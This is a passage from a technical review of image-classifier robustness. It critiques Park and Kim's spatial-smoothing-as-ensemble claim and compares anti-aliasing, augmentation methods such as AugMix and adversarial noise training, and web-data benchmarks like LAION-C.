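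Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match the scores beside them. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the NLL fell by 0.025, but the printed difference is 0.002. For ResNet-18 with dropout on ImageNet, it fell by 0.025, but the printed difference is 0.032. In a test of larger blur filters, two increases in ResNet-18's ECE are printed with a minus sign. These look like errors in the differences, and they do not change the overall pattern.

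Variation between experiments is a bigger concern. The ordinary ResNet-18 has 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in one of the paper's tables and 77.1% in another, and the ordinary ResNet-50 has 79.9% and 79.0%. These gaps are about as large as the gains from smoothing. Twenty gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of each one is uncertain.

### Which part of the layer helps?

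Park and Kim also tested the two steps separately on CIFAR-100 with MC dropout. In one variant, they bounded the values by dividing them by five instead of using tanh. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Network | Neither step | Tanh only | Division by five only | Blur only | Tanh and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| VGG-19 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
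| ResNet-18 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 80.1 |

Blur alone gave 1.3 of the 1.6 points of improvement for ResNet-18 and 0.9 of the 1.0 points for ResNet-50. Park and Kim explain that each stage of these networks already ends with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map to a standard range, and a ReLU. In their view, these two operations already have much of the same effect as the bounding step.

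The VGG results are harder to explain as an ensemble effect. Dividing the values by five, without averaging neighbours, improved VGG-16 nearly as much as the full layer did, and improved VGG-19 more than the full layer did. VGG networks are hard to train, and Park and Kim describe the networks' training loss as chaotic, so several unrelated changes may help just by making training easier.

The best blur size also depended on the network. A three-point filter worked best for VGG-16, and the two-point filter worked best for both ResNets. With a five-point filter, ResNet-50 was slightly less accurate than with no blur. Park and Kim suggest that self-attention, the main operation in vision transformers, could solve this problem. Self-attention replaces each point with a weighted average of other points, using weights computed from the image. Park and Kim followed up this idea in *How Do Vision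 Transformers Work?*, which compares self-attention with convolution.

### Results on corrupted images

Park and Kim tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C. They scored its probabilities with the *mean corruption NLL* (mCNLL), which is the mCE formula with NLL in place of the error rate. They described it in the main text as a plain average of NLL, but the formula in the appendix divides by AlexNet's NLL. They defined a mean corruption ECE the same way.

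Dividing by AlexNet's score is more of a problem for ECE than for error rates. If AlexNet has an ECE of 0.02 on one corruption type and 0.20 on another, a network with an ECE of 0.10 on both will score 5 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The first type then almost entirely determines the average, even though the network is equally well calibrated on both.

With smoothing, the plots show improvement on all three measures:

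- accuracy was higher, so mCE was lower, at every number of dropout samples;
- mCNLL was also lower at every number of samples;
- the mean corruption ECE fell too, and Park and Kim express most confidence in the improvement in the predicted probabilities.

These results appear only as plots, so readers cannot calculate whether accuracy on corrupted images rose more than would be expected from the gain of 1.0 to 1.6 points on clean images. The test also covers only one small network, on 32 by 32 pixel images.

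On ImageNet, Park and Kim ran a narrower test, adding random noise to the images in one frequency band at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 was most vulnerable to high-frequency noise, and smoothing made it more robust to that noise. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that a network given only low frequencies copes better with noise. But Park and Kim did not report an ImageNet-C score, so their results don't show whether smoothing helps with fog, contrast changes or compression in images of ordinary size.

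### Smoothing combined with real ensembles

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, two MC dropout samples with smoothing had about the same NLL as fifty without it. Park and Kim call this 25 times faster, or 22 times once they allow for the slower network. The 22 combines results from two experiments, because the slowdown was measured when training on ImageNet.

Fifty dropout samples are also not a very demanding baseline. They had an NLL of 0.848, and one run of a smoothed network without dropout came close, at 0.863. Most of the reduction in computation is therefore available without dropout sampling.

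Smoothing helped even when there were plenty of samples, which suggests that it is more than a substitute for extra samples. At fifty samples, adding smoothing lowered the NLL from 0.848 to 0.801 and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%. Park and Kim found that smoothing improves deep ensembles as well.

Averaging many separately trained networks already removes most of the variance between them, so a layer that only reduced this variance would help a large ensemble less than a single network. The gain from smoothing persists in large ensembles, which suggests that smoothing behaves like an ensemble in some ways but also does something that ordinary ensembling does not. This fits Park and Kim's argument that smoothing also averages out variation within an image and makes training easier.

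### Do the three arguments establish the claim?

Park and Kim show that smoothing, like an ensemble, reduces the variance of predictions, removes high-frequency signals and flattens the training loss. They call these properties "necessary conditions for ensembles", yet also write that a network with all three can be inferred to exploit the ensemble effect. That inference does not follow, because many things that are not ensembles might have all three properties too.

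To measure variance, they ran a network with dropout several times and compared its feature maps between runs. The variation built up from layer to layer and fell sharply after each smoothing layer. Variation between points within a map also fell. Any averaging filter would reduce variation in these ways, whether or not it improved accuracy. Multiplying every value by 0.5 would halve the standard deviation without combining any information.

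The argument about frequencies depends on the kind of ensemble. The proof represents an ensemble as a matrix of positive weights that mixes the points of a feature map, which already assumes averaging across space. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of different networks for the same image, and those networks have no spatial order.

Spatial smoothing and ensembling both reduce dropout noise. Park and Kim found that dropout adds mainly high-frequency noise to feature maps. Averaging many dropout runs would cancel this noise, and a blur weakens it. However, averaging keeps fine detail that appears in every run, such as the texture of fur, while a blur weakens that detail too.

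The third property is how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Training is harder if the loss rises steeply in some directions. Park and Kim measured this steepness by the largest eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which describe its strongest curvature. Dropout increased these eigenvalues, and smoothing reduced them. They also derived that the variance of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of predictions averaged during training, and averaging several dropout predictions in training improved the test NLL.

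This is good evidence that smoothing helps training. Smoothing also lowered the NLL on the training images, from 0.0220 to 0.0194 for ResNet-18 with dropout. That counts against Zhang's suggestion that blur acts as regularisation, which would normally worsen the fit to the training images. The members of a deep ensemble, however, train separately, so averaging their predictions cannot flatten the loss that any member trains on. A flatter loss therefore comes from averaging during training and is not a general property of ensembles.

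An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different mistakes, and none of the three arguments includes a test of whether the averaged points do. *Breaking the Central Bias* (2026) reports an extreme case in which image classifiers trained by evolutionary search all relied on pixels in the same central band of the picture, across 30 repeated training runs. The paper concludes that an ensemble of these classifiers would amount to a single model.

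Park and Kim justify averaging neighbours by their similarity, but ensembles need diversity, so the more similar the neighbours are, the less averaging can help. If each pair of points in a 2 by 2 block had a correlation of 0.67, averaging would leave about 75% of the variance, according to the variance formula for ensembles. Averaging helps most when neighbours agree about the content of the picture but have unrelated errors, and Park and Kim do not measure how far this is true.

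*Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* (2022) treats spatial averaging only as a way to suppress noise. It builds an ensemble within a network by averaging groups of feature maps at the same point. The averaged values come from different weights applied to the same part of the image, as in an ordinary ensemble.

### Global average pooling

Most modern convolutional networks average each feature map over the whole picture before the final classification, a step called *global average pooling*. Park and Kim regard it as an extreme case of spatial smoothing, in which the whole map is one block.

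The ensemble interpretation fits better here than anywhere else in the network. The final layer is linear: it multiplies the averaged features **z** by a set of weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. With *n* points,

$$W\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf z_i\right)+b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(W\mathbf z_i+b\right).$$

Classifying the average therefore gives exactly the same result as classifying each point separately and averaging the raw scores. In this sense, an ImageNet ResNet with a final map of 7 by 7 points is an ensemble of 49 classifiers with shared weights. It averages their scores before the softmax, rather than their probabilities. The equivalence is not exact for earlier smoothing layers, because the layers after them are not linear.

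The usual explanation for the success of global average pooling is that it has few parameters and so prevents overfitting. Park and Kim tested this by comparing average pooling with a larger classifier of several fully connected layers, and with global max pooling and global median pooling, which have as few parameters as average pooling. The table gives the accuracy of each method on CIFAR-100 in percent, with MC dropout.

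| Network | Fully connected layers | Maximum | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| VGG-19 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 |

Averaging accounts for most of the benefit in ResNet-50, where the average gains 2.2 points over the fully connected layers and the maximum gains only 0.3. In the VGG networks, the maximum does almost as well as the average, so averaging can explain very little of the improvement.

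Park and Kim conclude that the larger classifier does not overfit, because it usually fits the training images no better than global average pooling does. ResNet-18 is an exception and shows signs of overfitting. Its larger classifier has a lower NLL than global average pooling on the training images (0.0076 vs. 0.0124) but a higher one on the test images (1.040 vs. 0.841).

These results also matter for interpreting the large gains from smoothing in VGG, because the VGG networks in Park and Kim's smoothing experiments used the fully connected classifier. Replacing it with global average pooling raised VGG-16 from 68.8% to 72.3%, more than the rise to 71.4% from spatial smoothing in their main comparison. ResNets normally include global average pooling already, which may be one reason they gain less from smoothing.

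On CIFAR-100-C, the fully connected classifier was the least robust. The maximum, median and average were about equally robust in accuracy, but the average's predicted probabilities were the most robust.

### Ensemble or anti-aliasing?

Both Zhang and Vasconcelos et al. attribute the benefit of blurring to reduced aliasing. Park and Kim reject this explanation, mainly because of an experiment with *pre-activation* networks. These networks apply normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, as is usual, so each stage ends with unbounded values that may be negative. In a pre-activation VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, blurring alone worsened the NLL, but bounding the values before blurring improved it. Park and Kim report the same pattern for VGG-19, two ResNets and BlurPool.

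They reason that both versions blur before downsampling, so both should reduce aliasing, but only one helps. They conclude that blurring helps when it averages values that resemble probabilities.

A result from anti-aliasing research suggests a different reason. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) modified ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function before its first downsampling step. Adding a low-pass filter at the downsampling steps lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.8% to 79.0%, but also adding an activation function before the first filter raised it back to 81.5%.

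They explain the loss by noting that a blur and a convolution give the same result in either order. If no activation function comes before the first blur, the effect is the same as blurring the photograph itself, so the network never receives the fine detail. An activation function before the blur preserves some of that detail. For example, a convolution might respond to fine stripes with the values 1, −1, 1, −1. Averaging neighbours gives zero everywhere, the same as for a blank area. Applying a ReLU first turns the values into 1, 0, 1, 0, which average 0.5, so the stripes can still be distinguished from a blank area.

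Michaeli and colleagues added a quadratic activation function, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Its outputs have no upper limit and need not be positive, so it did not turn values into anything like probabilities.

The swapping rule also casts doubt on Park and Kim's interpretation of their experiment. Before downsampling, their pre-activation network with blur alone applies a ReLU, a convolution and then the blur. Except at the edges of the map, this is equivalent to applying the blur between the ReLU and the convolution. In effect, the blur averages values that have just passed through normalisation and a ReLU, which by their account should help rather than harm. A more plausible cause of the harm is that the last convolution can no longer use the detail that the blur removes.

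Blurring without bounding does not always do harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues blurred before the ReLU and still gained about 1 point on ImageNet. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) trained pre-activation ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and got 95.0% accuracy with BlurPool and 94.8% without it. The CIFAR-10 results are accuracies, while Park and Kim's result is an NLL on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, so the findings do not directly contradict each other.

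*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* uses the sharp frequency cut-off that Grabinski and colleagues later compared with ASAP. In their pre-activation ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points without lowering clean accuracy. This cut-off corresponds to a filter with some negative weights, so its output is not an average of neighbouring probabilities, and the gain is hard to explain as the effect of a spatial ensemble in Park and Kim's sense.

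Other methods reduce aliasing without an ordinary blur. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) also removes high frequencies, and reports clearly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) replaces blur in part of the network with an operation based on the magnitude of complex-valued filters. Networks with this operation were more accurate than those with blur at the same stability under small shifts. This fits the idea that reducing aliasing helps and that the loss of detail is a drawback of blurring.

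But reducing aliasing does not reliably improve accuracy or robustness. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments, BlurPool slightly raised accuracy but did not make predictions more stable when the picture moved (86.2% consistency, compared with 86.5% without it). The sharp cut-off raised consistency to 94.5%. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, and it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 0.3 points, from 74.4% to 74.7%, compared with a gain of 2.7 points in the ASAP study. The ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures was 95.1% in the 2022 study and 92.9% in the ASAP study, so differences in training may explain the smaller gain. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues concluded at the time that removing aliasing was not enough to make a network robust.

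Michaeli and colleagues' completely alias-free ConvNeXt was 1.1 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the original, which they attribute mostly to having to change its normalisation. They also tested corrupted ImageNet images under many shifts of less than a pixel, counting an image as correct only if the network classified every shifted copy correctly. The alias-free network lost no accuracy to these shifts, while the relative loss in the networks with aliasing grew with the severity of the corruption, from 5% to as much as 23%.

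One experiment could separate the two explanations fairly directly by adding Park and Kim's layer to a network whose downsampling is already alias-free, between two layers with the same resolution. Any improvement could not come from reduced aliasing during downsampling. Park and Kim came close to this when they tried a single smoothing layer at different depths of a ResNet-18. Smoothing helped most after the third of the four stages and least after the last. This result fits both explanations. No downsampling follows the last stage, so smoothing would help little there if it works by reducing aliasing. Park and Kim instead say that more averaging adds little there because global average pooling follows.

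The claim that smoothing behaves like an ensemble also needs a separate test. Abe and colleagues correlated the improvements from ensembles and larger networks image by image, and showed that both improve predictions on largely the same images. The same comparison between a smoothed network and a deep ensemble, on clean and corrupted images, would show whether the two correct the same errors. It would need a second smoothed network, trained from a different random start, to show how high the correlation is when the method is the same.

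## How do these gains compare and combine with training on altered images?

Training on altered images raises accuracy on ImageNet-C much more than blurring does. Two such methods, AugMix and adversarial noise training, each improved a ResNet-50 by 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for BlurPool. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix also gained far more than ensembles have. But part of the gain disappears on corruptions that don't resemble those in the benchmark, and some kinds of augmentation worsen an ensemble's calibration.

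### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from simple edits such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. They leave out edits that overlap with the benchmark, including noise, blur, contrast and brightness. For each training picture, the method works as follows:

1. Make three copies and apply a chain of one to three random edits to each, at random strengths.
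2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend this average with the original picture, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered picture.
5. Run the original and both altered pictures through the network. The training loss is the usual classification loss on the original plus a penalty for inconsistent predictions.

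A long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable. Mixing several short chains gives variety while keeping the object visible.

The penalty is a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the three predictions and *p̄* is their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{y}p_i(y)\ln\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

If there are two categories and the network gives the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three versions of a picture, the divergence is 0.19. If all three probabilities are 0.9, it is zero. Fort and colleagues used the same quantity to measure disagreement between ensemble members. An ensemble benefits when its members disagree about a picture, whereas AugMix trains one network to give the same answer for different versions of it.

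Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, adding the parts one at a time, and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with a single random chain per picture, 13.1% with mixed chains, and 11.2% with the penalty added. The single random chain therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement.

In one table of ImageNet results, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had an mCE of 68.4 and a clean error of 22.4%, compared with 80.6 and 23.9% for the ordinary network. AugMix's gain is therefore 12.2 points against that baseline, but only 8.3 against the mCE of 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error as the ordinary network. The table also lists BlurPool at 73.4, apparently 7.2 points better than ordinary training, but BlurPool gained only 3.0 points over its own baseline.

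### Adversarial noise training

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) train a classifier against a very small network that generates noise. The generator learns which noise of a fixed overall strength causes the most classification errors, while the classifier learns to classify images correctly despite it. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, the generator does not tailor the noise to each image.

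This method, called adversarial noise training (ANT), leaves half of each training batch clean. It adds noise from the current generator to another 30% and noise from earlier generators to the remaining 20%, so that the classifier stays robust to the earlier noise. Three times per epoch, a new generator starts from scratch. In the main version, the noise at neighbouring pixels can be related, which lets the generator produce small specks that look like snow.

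Training with ANT gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 63 and left its clean error unchanged at 23.9%, so better clean accuracy cannot explain any of the gain on corrupted images.

Rusak and colleagues also tried plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They tested all the networks in the table on the same files. The last column leaves out the three noise types.

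| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | Without noise types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| BlurPool | 77.0 | 41.4 | 44.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ANT | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |

ANT has the highest accuracy over all 15 corruption types, but AugMix is 3.4 points better when the noise types are excluded. On the remaining types, ANT is also no better than training with plain Gaussian noise, so its elaborate generator has no visible benefit there. On fog, ANT is about 2 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

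The result for Gaussian noise is still surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one type of noise did not help with another. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used far stronger noise. In their own training, they also started from a trained network and kept half the images clean.

### Gains and costs compared

The fairest available comparison between ensembling and training on altered images is on CIFAR-10-C. Sakai and colleagues' ensemble of ten ResNet-18s gained 2.8 points over a single ResNet-18, while AugMix gained 15.7 points in a single Wide ResNet. The architectures differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

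AugMix also helps with more types of corruption than blurring does. Zhang reports that BlurPool reliably improved results on 13 of the 15 types, while AugMix improved results on all 15 over its baseline.

AugMix and ANT add no computation at prediction time, because each produces a single ordinary network. BlurPool adds a little, and a five-member ensemble takes five times as much computation as a single network.

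AugMix and ensembling differ less in the computation needed for training. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AugMix's overhead as limited. That is true of making the altered images, but the penalty requires running three images through the network instead of one. Siedel and colleagues found that NoisyMix, a later method with the same kind of penalty, took 2.1 to 2.7 times as long per epoch as ordinary training. On ImageNet, AugMix was also trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual 90, so its total training computation may approach that of a five-member ensemble.

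ANT requires an already trained network, another 80 epochs of training, and training for the generators. Vasconcelos and colleagues say it takes significantly more computation than their blur filters and reaches a comparable corruption error. But the filters came close to ANT only when combined with RandAugment, which gave an mCE of 65.5.

### How much of the gain depends on similarity to the test?

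Mintun and colleagues asked whether augmentation makes a network robust in general or mainly prepares it for corruptions that resemble the training edits. To find out, they needed a way to measure how similar an edit is to a corruption.

They took a network trained without special augmentation and used the values in its last hidden layer as a description of each picture. An edit *t* then has the description

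$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right],$$

the average change it causes in those values over 100 pictures. They described each corruption in the same way, averaging over 100 random instances of it. Finally, they drew 100,000 edits from an augmentation method and measured the distance from the corruption to the *closest* one. They call this the minimal sample distance.

They chose the closest edit rather than the average one because of a small experiment in which they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise, so a few similar examples are enough to keep it low.

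To test the measure, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 subsets of AugMix's nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so subsets with an edit closer to the corruption tended to have a lower error. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

Some edits resemble corruptions in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, Rusak and colleagues note that reducing the number of colour levels, one of AugMix's edits, looks much like JPEG compression.

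Mintun and colleagues chose the ten unfamiliar corruptions in their new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, from 30 candidates. They include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, a single repeating stripe pattern, bright sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise. The table shows how much each method lowered the average error of a ResNet-50 on the two sets. DeepAugment alters pictures by passing them through an image-processing network whose internal calculations have been disturbed, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints them in the style of paintings.

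| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |

The shares for ANT and DeepAugment are less certain, because those networks came ready-trained with different settings.

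Even these figures may overstate ANT's gain. Its error on one new type, blue-noise sampling, fell from 68.6% to 35.8%, which accounts for 3.3 points of its 3.8-point gain. Mintun and colleagues admit that this type resembles impulse noise and that their distance measure may have failed to detect the similarity. AugMix gets about half of its remaining gain from the same type.

Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data, including a vision transformer, did not do consistently worse on the new set, so it is not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues did not test ensembles or blur layers. Neither method trains on pictures that resemble particular corruptions, so one might expect them to keep a larger share of their smaller gains on the new set, but that remains to be tested.

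### Ensembles trained with augmentation

Augmentation changes what each network learns, and ensembling averages the results. Their accuracy gains partly add up, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* that combining the two can make calibration worse.

They mainly studied Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The table gives their results for deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with ECE in percent. CAMixup is their proposed remedy.

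| Training of the members | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Corrupted ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.7 | 0.8 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 6.2 | 83.3 | 8.0 |
| CAMixup | 97.0 | 1.9 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| AugMix | 97.4 | 0.6 | 89.5 | 3.3 |

Mixup improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but it made the ensemble's clean ECE almost eight times as high. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern for MC dropout and BatchEnsemble on CIFAR. On ImageNet, where they tested only BatchEnsemble, ECE rose only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

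They trace the problem to the blended labels, which make each network less confident. This helps a single network, which is usually overconfident, but averaging several networks lowers confidence further and makes the combined prediction underconfident. Suppose a network trained with Mixup is right on 95% of clean pictures with an average confidence of 0.92. If averaging four such networks raises accuracy to 96% and lowers confidence to 0.89, the gap grows from 3 points to 7. Label smoothing, which also softens the targets, had a similar effect. Networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted pictures, so the lower confidence is useful there.

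CAMixup applies Mixup only to categories in which the network's average confidence is at least as high as its accuracy. It compares the two on held-out pictures after each epoch to choose the categories for the next epoch. In a BatchEnsemble, it applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs, but to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Clean accuracy was at most about 0.2 points lower than with ordinary Mixup.

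The remedy worked well for BatchEnsemble, whose clean ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.4% with Mixup to 1.2%, lower than the 1.8% without Mixup. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, it only partly solved the problem for deep ensembles, whose clean ECE remained more than twice that of the ordinary ensemble. Temperature scaling improved calibration further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix can be combined with ensembles without harming calibration. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but on CIFAR-100 AugMix raised a deep ensemble's ECE on clean images from 2.1% to 5.1%, although it lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 13.8% to 6.7%. AugMix leaves the labels unchanged, so softened labels cannot be the only cause of worse calibration on clean images. AugMix's penalty may also reduce confidence, because it pulls the prediction for a clean image towards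 the predictions for harder, altered versions of it.

In these combinations, most of the improvement on corrupted pictures comes from augmentation. AugMix raised the deep ensemble's accuracy on them by 12.7 points. In earlier tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a single, smaller Wide ResNet with AugMix reached 88.8%, 0.7 points below the ensemble of four. The training differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that averaging adds little to accuracy once AugMix is in use.

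Stickland and Murray (2020) report a similar result for BatchEnsemble in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*. BatchEnsemble alone raised a ResNeXt's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.5% to 27.0%. With a modified AugMix, the error was about 11.5%.

They also gave each member a different strength of augmentation. This lowered the ECE on corrupted images for all three kinds of augmentation they tried, with no clear effect on accuracy. With AugMix, ECE fell only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 10.7% to 10.2% on CIFAR-100-C. The varied strengths were also slightly milder on average, so variety may not be the only reason ECE fell.

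Blur filters combine with augmentation too, as the results with RandAugment showed.

### Stylised synthetic pictures

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues combined three kinds of altered training data. About half of the training images came from a diffusion model, a program that generates images. Style transfer then repainted some of the real and synthetic images, each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. TrivialAugment also applied a random simple edit.

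The style transfer shifts and rescales each feature map of the picture so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's corresponding map, and a second network turns the result back into an image. If a map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the painting's has 5 and 3, a value of 3 becomes 3 × (3 − 2)/1 + 5 = 8. Siedel and colleagues reason that synthetic pictures have convincing shapes but unrealistic textures, so replacing the textures lets the classifier learn mainly from the shapes.

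With a Wide ResNet, the full combination raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 48.8% to 71.6%, and clean accuracy from 77.4% to 82.4%. On CIFAR-100-C, synthetic pictures alone gave 52.0%, style transfer alone 62.3% and TrivialAugment alone 65.9%. The full combination's gain was about two thirds as large on the CIFAR-100 version of Mintun and colleagues' test, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 61.6%.

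After 600 epochs, the best version led NoisyMix by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100-C and 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C. These leads are somewhat uncertain because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for their own method. The lead on Tiny-ImageNet-C was much larger, at 50.2% compared with 41.3%. But the synthetic images for that test came from a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, so the classifier indirectly benefited from far more data. Style transfer made each epoch 2.6 to 2.7 times as long. There are no results on full-size ImageNet images.

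### Selecting robust features directly

*Suppress and Diversify*, from August 2026, changes the network's filters during training instead of relying only on altered pictures. It calls a feature robust if a corruption changes it little relative to the change in the picture:

$$D=\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}<\gamma,$$

where *x* is the clean picture, *h*(*x*) its corrupted copy, *z* and *ẑ* the corresponding feature values, and *γ* a chosen threshold. Both differences are normalised for size. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from the early layers to the deeper ones.

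The method acts on the first stage of the network during the first few epochs. Between epochs, it compares the feature maps of clean and corrupted images and records the set of filters that responded most consistently. It then keeps the more robust half of that set and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reshuffled copies of the ones it kept. Ordinary training then continues. The extra work takes about 0.01% of an epoch's training time, and prediction requires no extra computation.

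The table gives ResNet-50 results without the method, then with it. Both test columns show mCE scores. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better training settings.

| Other training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Mixup | 76.7 → 74.9 | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
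| Modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

The method lowers mCE on ImageNet-C by 3.6 to 5.0 points, more than BlurPool does, but it also lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Its gain on ImageNet-C is therefore larger than clean accuracy would predict.

But on the less familiar corruptions, the gain shrinks to about 1 point or less, and with AugMix the score gets slightly worse. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but it mostly discusses an average over four test sets, which hides this difference. The result is more encouraging for ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, whose mCE fell by about 3 points on both sets.

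## Does the benchmark still measure robustness for models trained on web images?

ImageNet-C still measures how well a web-trained model handles noise, blur, fog and compression. But it no longer reliably tests how the model handles corruptions it has never seen, because that requires clean training images. Web datasets contain images of every quality, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar images.

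In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this argument about models trained on LAION, a family of open collections of captioned web pictures, the larger of which hold billions. Many current vision models begin with CLIP training, in which a network learns to match pictures with their captions. These models do much better on ImageNet-C than networks trained only on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues suspect that part of this lead comes from "a smaller train-test gap". If so, a web-trained model could also have high effective robustness simply because the ordinary models that define the trend were trained on fewer degraded pictures.

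### Are the test corruptions in the training data?

Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures that resemble the noise, blur, weather and digital groups. The search does not show how common these pictures are, or that they cause the high scores. A few such pictures might be enough, since Mintun and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network handled impulse noise well until almost none of its training pictures contained it. A direct test would be to train the same model on a web collection with and without the degraded pictures.

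For a test that web pictures would not give away, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short line segments, each in the average colour of its area.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
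- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs onto it.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 by 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion has five levels. The test set, LAION-C, has 273 pictures in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gives more than 130,000 distorted copies. The table shows some of the results for 58 models and for people. Clean accuracy is measured on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while the other columns use the 16 broad ones, where random guessing would score about 6%.

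| Model or observer | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C (%) | Mosaic (%) | Luminance Checkerboard (%) | Stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches, LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches, larger ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 71.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-H, LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
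| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |
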